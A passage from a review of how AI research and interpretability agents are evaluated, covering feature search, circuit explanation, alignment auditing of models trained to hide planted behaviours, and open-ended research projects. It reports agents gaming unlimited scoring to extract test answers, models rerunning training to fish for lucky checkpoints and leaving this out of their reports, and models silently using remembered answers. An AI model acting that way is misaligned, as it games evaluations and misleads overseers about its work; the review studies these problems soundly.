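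Opus 5 found the reference feature in 57 of its 60 investigations but submitted it in only 25. In 27 others, it tested the feature directly and then chose something else. Sonnet 5 found the feature in 54 investigations and submitted it in 24, often without testing it directly. Both models submitted it about 44% of the times they found it, and Opus 5's extra testing didn't bring its choices any closer to the reference. Some of those rejections may have been right, as the real estate case shows, but judgement seems to have limited these agents more than their ability to search.

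### What a score per query would need

Points per request is a poor measure of taste because it rewards stopping early. If an agent made one request and submitted the top feature on the list, an overall score of 14 would be enough to beat Kimi K3's 13.4 points per request. Opus 5's failed Portuguese feature scored about 14. GPT-5.5 also ranks well above Opus 5 on this measure, although it found much worse features.

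Subtracting points for each request works better. With a penalty of one point per request, Kimi K3 scores 60.9, Sonnet 5 scores 58.2, Opus 4.8 scores 57.6, and Opus 5 falls from second place to fourth with 56.5. Kimi K3 stays first whatever the size of the penalty, because it has the highest score before the penalty and no agent made fewer requests. But a request can contain one text or 64, and Sol put about three times as many texts into each request as Gemini 3.8 Flash did. If the penalty were per text instead, Sol would lose the most points.

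Calculating a compute multiplier would require more information. The agent would have to name its current best feature after every request, so that someone could later score each one and see how quickly the agent improved. An expert would have to do the same with the same instrument. Tan and colleagues have no such record, because their expert baseline is a stored feature, taken from a public library or chosen with a standard procedure, rather than a person doing the search. Nobody knows how many requests a good interpretability researcher would need, or whether the researcher would pick the reference feature.

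Even with all this, the score would describe agents that had no reason to limit their requests. They had an hour per task, with no limit on steps and no penalty for requests, and might well search differently if each request were penalised. A score per query would also leave out how much an agent thought between requests, and would count a decisive text, such as Sol's restaurant request, the same as a redundant one.

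### Choosing by correlation or by causal effect

The agents chose features by what activates them, but a third of their score depended on what the features do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that these two properties rarely go together. One feature responds to the word "primary", but steering with it at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature leads the model to write about hair, although the tokens that activate it most are not words for hair. An agent that looked for a hair feature by sending texts about hair might easily discard this one.

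Arad and colleagues measure a feature's effect on output with one forward pass. They amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the feature's direction become more likely. In Gemma 2 models, this output score was typically near zero in the first half of the layers. SAEScientist-Bench uses layers 9 and 20 of 42, both in that half, so good steering features are probably rare where the agents were searching, though the Portuguese reference shows that some exist.

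Dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average steering result on a public benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower scores that earlier researchers had reported for SAEs. The gains over their own unfiltered features are 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

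Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that better probe texts can't fully solve the problem. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first then correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone does nothing, and no amount of natural text will reveal this. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the model's activity in a direction that the observed texts never do, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless something else is known about how the model responds.

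What settles the matter is access to the model's gradients. The estimated effect of an intervention is

effect ≈ average over prompts of (change in activity × slope of the output)

This is the same linear approximation that attribution patching uses, and it takes one backward pass per prompt. In four language models, Guo and colleagues compared it with predictions from a regression of the output on each feature's activity. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where anything changed, and the regression did so in 17–35%. The regression did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there.

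Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma-2-9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test of importance ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Switching off the top feature had little effect, while switching off the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so the totals are better evidence. In 28 comparisons, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, the statistical test 3 times and the regression once. On Gemma-2-2B, however, switching off the sets of features chosen by the statistical test changed the output more, on average, than switching off the sets chosen by the gradient.

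The linear approximation also fails when steering is strong. Guo and colleagues found that it held up well when they steered at a feature's highest observed activity, but broke down for most features at five times that level. SAEScientist-Bench steered the Portuguese reference at a strength of 160, about three and a half times its reading of 45.58 on the passage about Brazil. A gradient might therefore not reliably predict the benchmark's own steering score.

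An agent could still use correlation to make a shortlist and a causal test to choose from it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), for example, ranks features by how much more often they activate on task prompts than on neutral ones and keeps the top 300. It then sets each one to a fixed strength and drops those that barely change the model's predictions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

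The benchmark's repeated runs suggest how much a causal test could help. Grok 4.6 submitted the same feature all three times on only 35% of tasks. Its average steering score was 31.47, but keeping its best submission for each task would have raised the score to 46.00, closing more than half of the gap to the reference. Grok 4.6 couldn't identify its best submissions because it couldn't steer. Giving agents a small number of steering tests would let them compare candidates directly, and would also show whether they use the limited tests on the most promising ones.

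### Other agents that investigate features

SAEScientist-Bench gives agents the concept to look for, so it doesn't measure how well they choose one. Other systems narrow the task in different ways.

In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with a feature and has to explain what activates it. It proposes several explanations, writes a text to test each one, and accepts, rejects or revises them. An automated labeller had described one feature as detecting negative contractions. The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

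Han and colleagues report some evidence on how widely an agent should search. Starting with 15 explanations instead of 10 used 19% more tokens per turn, but raised the accuracy of predicted activations only from 0.664 to 0.667. They don't give the number of tests per feature, so readers can't compare the agent's efficiency with Kimi K3's. Their other measure is whether texts written from an explanation activate the feature. They call this causal validity, but it doesn't test how the feature affects the model's behavior.

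The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) studies both the input and output sides of each feature. When a scan of the vocabulary in one short context revealed little about a feature, the agent repeated the scan in a different context and found a pattern. An agent following a fixed procedure would have recorded the feature as uninterpretable.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines search and explanation. Given a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", the system runs statistical tests on every feature, and a model judge then screens the candidates. For five language families, the tests produced 8,353 candidates and the judge kept 69. The search itself is statistical, and the agent uses judgement mainly when screening candidates and later testing explanations. Steering is optional and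 doesn't affect the ranking.

Explaining one feature took 13 model calls and cost about $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, compared with one call for a simple label. The benefit of the extra calls is less clear. Each original explanation competed with four revisions, so a revision would win 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revision won for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With GPT-4o mini, a revision won only 64% of the time, so the original won more often than the average revision.

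They also ran the search on a small model. Other researchers had spent about a day tracing how this model closes quotation marks in Python code, and had found four neurons by hand. The search took under two minutes and recovered two of them. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks. This neuron didn't stand out because the search looked for neurons that respond to one category of code more than to the others, and single and double quotation marks were separate categories.

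## Agents explaining circuits and finding planted behaviours

SAEScientist-Bench grades agents against a stored reference feature for each concept. Grading an explanation of how a model carries out a whole task requires a different answer key. It can come from published explanations, measurements of the model itself, or an answer planted in the model beforehand.

### Published explanations as the answer key

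Replication-based evaluation scores an agent on whether it reaches human researchers' published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six published circuits. The best known is the GPT-2 Small circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. "Name mover" heads, for example, copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

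The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, by now an old model. It received a list of each circuit's components and had to explain what each one does. It could look at which words an attention head attends to, patch a component's activity, or apply the logit lens, which turns activity partway through the model into the words that activity would predict. In each round it interpreted the latest results, listed several hypotheses and chose its next experiments. Afterwards, Opus 4.1 grouped the components by function. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published ones, and the agent got credit if the match was correct.

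The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a baseline that designed no experiments. A fixed procedure ran every tool on ten sentences, using random sentences for patching, and Opus 4.1 wrote the explanations in one pass. The two systems did about equally well, and both came fairly close to the experts.

The agent did not necessarily choose its experiments badly. It started with attention and logit-lens readings for ten sentences, which made up much of the baseline's evidence. Its instructions also required patching and told it to observe before intervening, so part of the research plan came from Haklay and colleagues.

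The score also doesn't measure how an agent reaches its answer. While studying one name mover head, the agent tried sentences about companies and celestial bodies instead of people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't mention this limit, so the finding could not raise the agent's score, even though the baseline had no way to make it.

An agent can score well by guessing. One circuit predicts that a war that began in 1732 ended in a later year. Its published explanation puts eight attention heads in one group and four MLPs (components that process each position separately) in another, so an agent could reproduce the grouping exactly by sorting the parts by type. In the largest circuit, 40 of the 64 published labels are "value fetcher", so an agent that gave every head this label would be right 63% of the time.

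### When the published label is doubtful

Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. In the IOI circuit of another small model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

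The label may still be defensible, because the earlier researchers were describing the head's role in IOI sentences, and a head can behave differently elsewhere. But an agent that reported the inconsistency would lose points. Haklay and colleagues also found that several of the value fetchers did not behave as described across 500 examples.

### What the agent already knew

As in the tests of idea choice, a model may remember the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run anything, it gave the published role of at least 16 of the 18 heads in the test. During its investigation, it had not mentioned recognising the task. Its explanations mostly avoided the IOI paper's vocabulary and were sometimes wrong, so a reader would not have suspected that it knew the answers. Asked about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box,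 it said it did not know the paper, then guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

To find out whether the systems relied on memory or evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each IOI result with a scrambled copy of itself:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The system receives the real results when α is 0 and only noise when α is 1. The accuracy of both systems dropped substantially once α passed 0.7. A system answering from memory would do equally well at any α, so both needed the evidence.

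Noise made little difference when α was below 0.7, which is harder to interpret. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may have stayed visible. If a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the correct name, the noisy data still show at least 0.26 on that name in every sentence when α is 0.7. If the scrambled part lands on a different word each time, a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing sentences.

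Clean results might also help a model recognise a circuit it has read about. Researchers could partly test for this by renumbering the heads within each layer before the agent sees them. Anything the agent remembered about a head by its number would then apply to the wrong head.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. One set of a head's weights determines where it looks, and another determines what it copies from there. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues swapped one set at a time and recorded how much the model's next-word predictions changed over 40 examples:

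distance = (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they copy) / 2

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predictions before and after are identical.

In a good grouping, heads are close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score captures this. If a head's average distance is a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, then

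silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a grouping's score is the average over its heads. The table leaves out the circuit for years, whose attention heads all belong to one group.

| Circuit | Random grouping | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best of 15 | One-pass baseline, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
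| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

On average over the five circuits, the agent got 63% of the way from random to expert and the baseline got 57%, so the agent's experiments helped little on this measure either. The agent's best grouping beat the experts' on three circuits, partly because it was the best of fifteen, picked with the same measure. A laboratory without an answer key could still use the measure to choose among repeated runs.

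The measure also has gaps. It would treat two heads as interchangeable if neither does anything on the test sentences, and it might fail to match two heads that do the same job in distant layers if the model encodes information differently in those layers. An agent could also group the heads perfectly while describing every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

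### Checking the research by running its code

Evaluators can also examine the research behind an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability projects by reading the report, running the code, repeating the experiments and testing whether the finding carries over to new inputs or another model.

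They applied it to 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as which circuit handles sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure overstates the problem because it includes errors such as mismatched array shapes, which the research agents often fixed a few steps later.

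Some of the other failures concern judgement. In a replication of the IOI circuit, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was remembering the published conclusion. In a project on unanswerable questions, the agent used the right control, comparing the removal of its circuit with the removal of random components. Removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect, but the agent still claimed that the circuit was important. Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake in its search for a Portuguese feature.

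The checking agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found and reported 51 others. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because an item counted as failed if any of the agent's three runs failed it. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. However, they were three of the study's authors, they saw only one of the three runs, and only one of them reviewed each project.

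This kind of check could remove unsound work before anyone judges it for taste. The agent took under half an hour to check most AI-written projects, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project. But a dull experiment can pass every item on the list, and Bai and colleagues leave novelty and contribution to human reviewers.

### Circuits planted in advance

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by building a model whose mechanism they already know. The compiler Tracr turns a short program, such as one that counts how often "x" has appeared, into a transformer that carries it out step by step. The resulting weights look unlike those of ordinary models, so the InterpBench collection contains more natural-looking models trained to use the same circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, took 84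 of these models and wrote down the role of each of their 163 components.

The agent, HyVE, works on one component at a time. It observes the component, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. At the end it assigns each component one of five role labels, describes the role in words, and says what task the model performs. The last two rows of the table come from hand-graded samples covering 17 components.

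| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from the observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Quality of the planned test (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

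The role labels are easier to get right than they seem, since an agent that always answered "mapper" would be correct for 44% of components. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but had the lowest explanation scores of the three leading models, apparently because nearly half of its code failed. Ranking the models by final score would therefore put GPT-5.4 behind two that planned worse tests. To avoid this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every model in TasteVal the same Coder, and a circuit benchmark could do the same.

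Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage, so the first hypothesis went straight into the explanation. The share of correctly described tasks fell by 14 points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Testing therefore helped, but each model kept most of its score without it.

An agent can get this far partly because it sees five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues gave the coding tool Claude Code the same information and let it work as it liked. Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of them, relied on observation in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It described the tasks correctly just as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model, although its explanations of individual components were worse. Even with a planted answer, scoring only the final description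 can fail to show whether an agent did the research. Scoring each component separately helps, and a benchmark could also withhold credit when no causal test supports the explanation.

### Behaviours planted in advance

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to do something odd or harmful and to hide it, and another team or an agent has to identify the planted behaviour. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an agent that investigates such models by chatting with them, searching their training data and reading their internal features. In one run, the agent inferred from the features that a model might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

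The agent succeeded 13% of the time on a model with a secret goal, whereas three of four human teams had succeeded on the same model. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That rise doesn't require any copy to have better judgement, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. But the agent combining the findings would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

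Anthropic found that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This evidence comes from a single planted goal, and Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, made-up citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They trained each model to show one behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained it not to confess in one of two ways. This produced 56 models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and it had one extra tool in each condition. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and a single correct guess could count as a success.

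| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

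Five of the tools used the target's internal activity: SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activity in words). On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. SAEs and the logit lens did little for any type of model.

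One exception was a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards AI governance. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two helper tools that need no access to the model's internals.

Investigators in AuditBench only have to identify what the model does, so these results don't show that interpretability is useless for finding mechanisms. An investigator can discover that a model flatters users by talking to it. Explaining which components produce the flattery would require internal tools, but AuditBench has no known correct explanations to check the answer against.

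### Which tools the agents chose, and how they used them

The helper's effect is perhaps the closest AuditBench comes to measuring experimental taste. The agent could make the target continue raw text with or without a helper, and the main difference was who wrote the inputs. The tool didn't improve the success rate on average when the agent wrote them, but raised it by more than 20 points when a helper wrote a varied batch. Part of this gain must come from quantity, since the helper ran many inputs at once. Giving the agent and the helper the same number of inputs would separate the effect of quantity from the effect of who wrote them.

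In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. When the agent could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. Such an experiment can reveal very little, like the linear probe in the Portuguese example.

Some tools did harm by drawing agents' attention to the wrong things. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with no extra tool. In half of those runs, the agents asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the tool almost never raised. Steering targets towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and agents followed up on these false reports.

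Agents also missed good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool reported a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it, and they expect stronger agents to narrow it. Comparing tools by how well agents perform with them therefore also measures the agents' judgement, and a better tool may look worse because the agent doesn't know what to do with its output.

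### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow topic can leave traces that show up even when the model is discussing something else. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method.

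The training method greatly affected how easily four interpretability techniques found the same quirk. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, often produced models that were harder to interpret. Models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's replies were generally even harder. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate varied similarly, from 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model to 22.2% with the hardest, averaged over all tools. An agent's score therefore depends heavily on how the test's designers chose to train the models.

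Some models barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model. Only seven passed, so an agent that finds nothing in one of the other six may still have searched well.

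It is also unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. Builders can try to make their models more realistic, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several criteria for this. It finds that the criteria correlate with how easy a model is to audit, but it doesn't show that realism is the cause. Builders could also overoptimise for the criteria.

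In a rare direct comparison, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers that Llama-3-8B had learned in ordinary training. They worked out the roles of the circuit's ten components with their own interventions, and three people graded the agents' descriptions.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
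| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini explained the planted circuits best but gave by far the worst explanations of the natural circuit. The natural circuit contains components whose activity points to the right answer but which hardly affect the output, and Gemini often mistook them for causes. It apparently had fewer chances to make this mistake on the small planted circuits. One circuit with ten components is too little evidence to rank the models in general, but the result suggests that scores on planted circuits alone are not enough for choosing an interpretability agent.

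Researchers can still grade each experiment separately with planted circuits, which they can't do with natural ones. Suppose they build a model in which a single direction causes the Portuguese replies, and ask the agent after every result how probable it thinks each explanation is. If an ablation raises the agent's probability for the true explanation from 60% to 87%, the ablation scores log₂(0.87/0.60), or about 0.54 bits. An agent would lose many bits whenever it became sure of a wrong explanation. Planting the same mechanism with several training methods would show whether an agent's choices of experiment are good in general or only suit one way of building the test.

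## Open-ended projects and use inside laboratories

In a real project, nobody knows the answer in advance, as they would if they had planted the circuit themselves. The agent has to think of the hypotheses itself and decide when it has enough evidence. The final result depends on both judgement and coding skill, but evaluators can read the agents' logs to see which experiments they chose and how they reacted to each result.

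### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions by other researchers that were not yet public. The agent had to answer each question and write its own paper, which an author of the original paper then graded as a conference reviewer would. Because the submissions were not public, the agent could not have memorised the answers or found them online, and each grader had already spent months on the same problem.

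Both questions concern what happens inside models. The first was how a language model's personas, the characters it can take on, are structured and how well researchers can control them. The second was how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose framework. For each project it had GPU credits, $3,000 to spend on model use, and six days, including a one-day extension.

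In the personas project, the agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, then dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that trained traits would carry over to untrained behaviours, but gave up this claim after one early test found no effect. It then used far more compute to show that the negative result held in several other models. After a reviewing model rejected a draft, the agent compared its approach with a rival steering method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim.

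In the project on shifting data, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never returned to the search. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

| Grade | Personas | Shifting data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
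| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both overall grades are clear rejections. The reviewer of the personas paper thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. The other reviewer objected that a few unsuccessful signals don't show that no signal exists, and called the inference "a huge leap".

Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and the literature reviews impressed them. The agents also handled nearly all the engineering without help. They seem to have gone wrong mainly after the first results came in, when they had to decide what those results meant and what to try next.

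### Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

The agents mostly rejected ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, which is risky. Suppose each of six approaches has a 30% chance of working, and a small test detects a working approach only half the time but never gives a false positive. After one failed test, an approach still has an 18% chance of working. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works falls only from 88% to 69% after all six tests fail. An agent in this position should run a larger test of the most promising approach before concluding that the problem has no solution.

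The agents also began with their most ambitious idea. That can be the right order, as in Weitzman's example of the two technologies, but only if a failed test means the idea is wrong. With weak tests, an agent that starts with its best idea will discard it first and end up with its least interesting one. The reviewer of the personas paper observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and duller as it went on.

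More criticism didn't solve this. The agents could send drafts to a reviewing model and three outside reviewing tools. The reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

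The Opus 4.8 agents spent less than half of the money for model use and never ran a larger experiment, though they had plenty left for one. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the project on shifting data with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate, and ran short before it could run a larger experiment. It did find a real dataset with a natural shift, which Opus 4.8 had hardly used, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

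It is harder to say how much of this is a failure of taste. Kirgis and colleagues attribute it to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, while some of their co-authors see faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report that nothing had worked. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Perhaps most importantly, no human researcher was given the same six days for comparison. A person might also have written a weak paper, but probably would not have given up on every approach in the first 14 hours.

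### Matching a method that people had found

Another way to grade a whole project is to hide a recent human discovery and see whether an agent can find something as good. Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, describe such a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The hidden discovery was a training method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had no internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

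On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. After adjusting for this and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules, Owen and Bye credit Sol with 15% of the gain. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model can do.

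When the agents stopped making progress, they spent compute on nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show that both models knew the practice would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports gave long descriptions of new mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

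The strongest human experts in TasteVal also repeated runs, but they did so to measure random variation. An evaluator who checked only whether runs were repeated would give both groups the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to look at what each group concluded from the repeats.

Owen and Bye also tested models that already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, perhaps because a mistake in its implementation made a good idea look bad. Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

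A low score on such a project therefore can't show by itself that an agent lacks good ideas. Running the same model with and without the paper can help separate weak ideas from weak execution. The score with the paper shows how much the model loses in carrying out a good idea, and the difference between the two scores shows how much being given the idea helped.

SDPO is also a high bar because it is a published success. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU hours would presumably find nothing comparable, and the comparison omits their failures. *ResearchGym* (2026) hides the methods of several papers instead of one and tests whether an agent can beat the existing baselines. An agent based on GPT-5, now an old model, did so in 1 of 15 runs.

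### Projects with a reliable score

Agents have done much better when they could check each idea against a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for the difficulty people would have in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

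score = (result − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the strong model reaches 80% with correct answers, and a new method gets it to 75%, the method scores 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000. Several of the agents' successful methods followed directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so expert expectations are also an imperfect standard for judging research taste.

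The comparison with people is less impressive than it appears from these numbers, because the researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents exploited the unlimited scoring by changing the prediction for a single test example and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up.

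Tests on new data are better evidence. With only its settings changed, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the human baseline. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

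The 97% here and the 15% in Epoch AI's test are relative to different baselines. Owen and Bye compared their agents with a discovery good enough to publish, while Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared theirs with a week of tuning. The problem Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose also used small models that took less than two hours to train, so agents could try many ideas and quickly learn which ones worked.

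That feedback also changes the value of quick experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, the agents checked an idea's main assumption with a quick experiment before committing to full training. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also ran quick experiments, but they had no feedback to show when a result was misleading. Interpretability agents usually lack that feedback too, so success on a scored problem may not carry over to their work.

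One of the agents' methods scored 0.93, partly by searching the strong model's internal activity for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. The score shows that the direction was useful for training. An interpretability researcher would want to know whether the model uses that direction to represent truth, which the score doesn't show.

### What different starting points add

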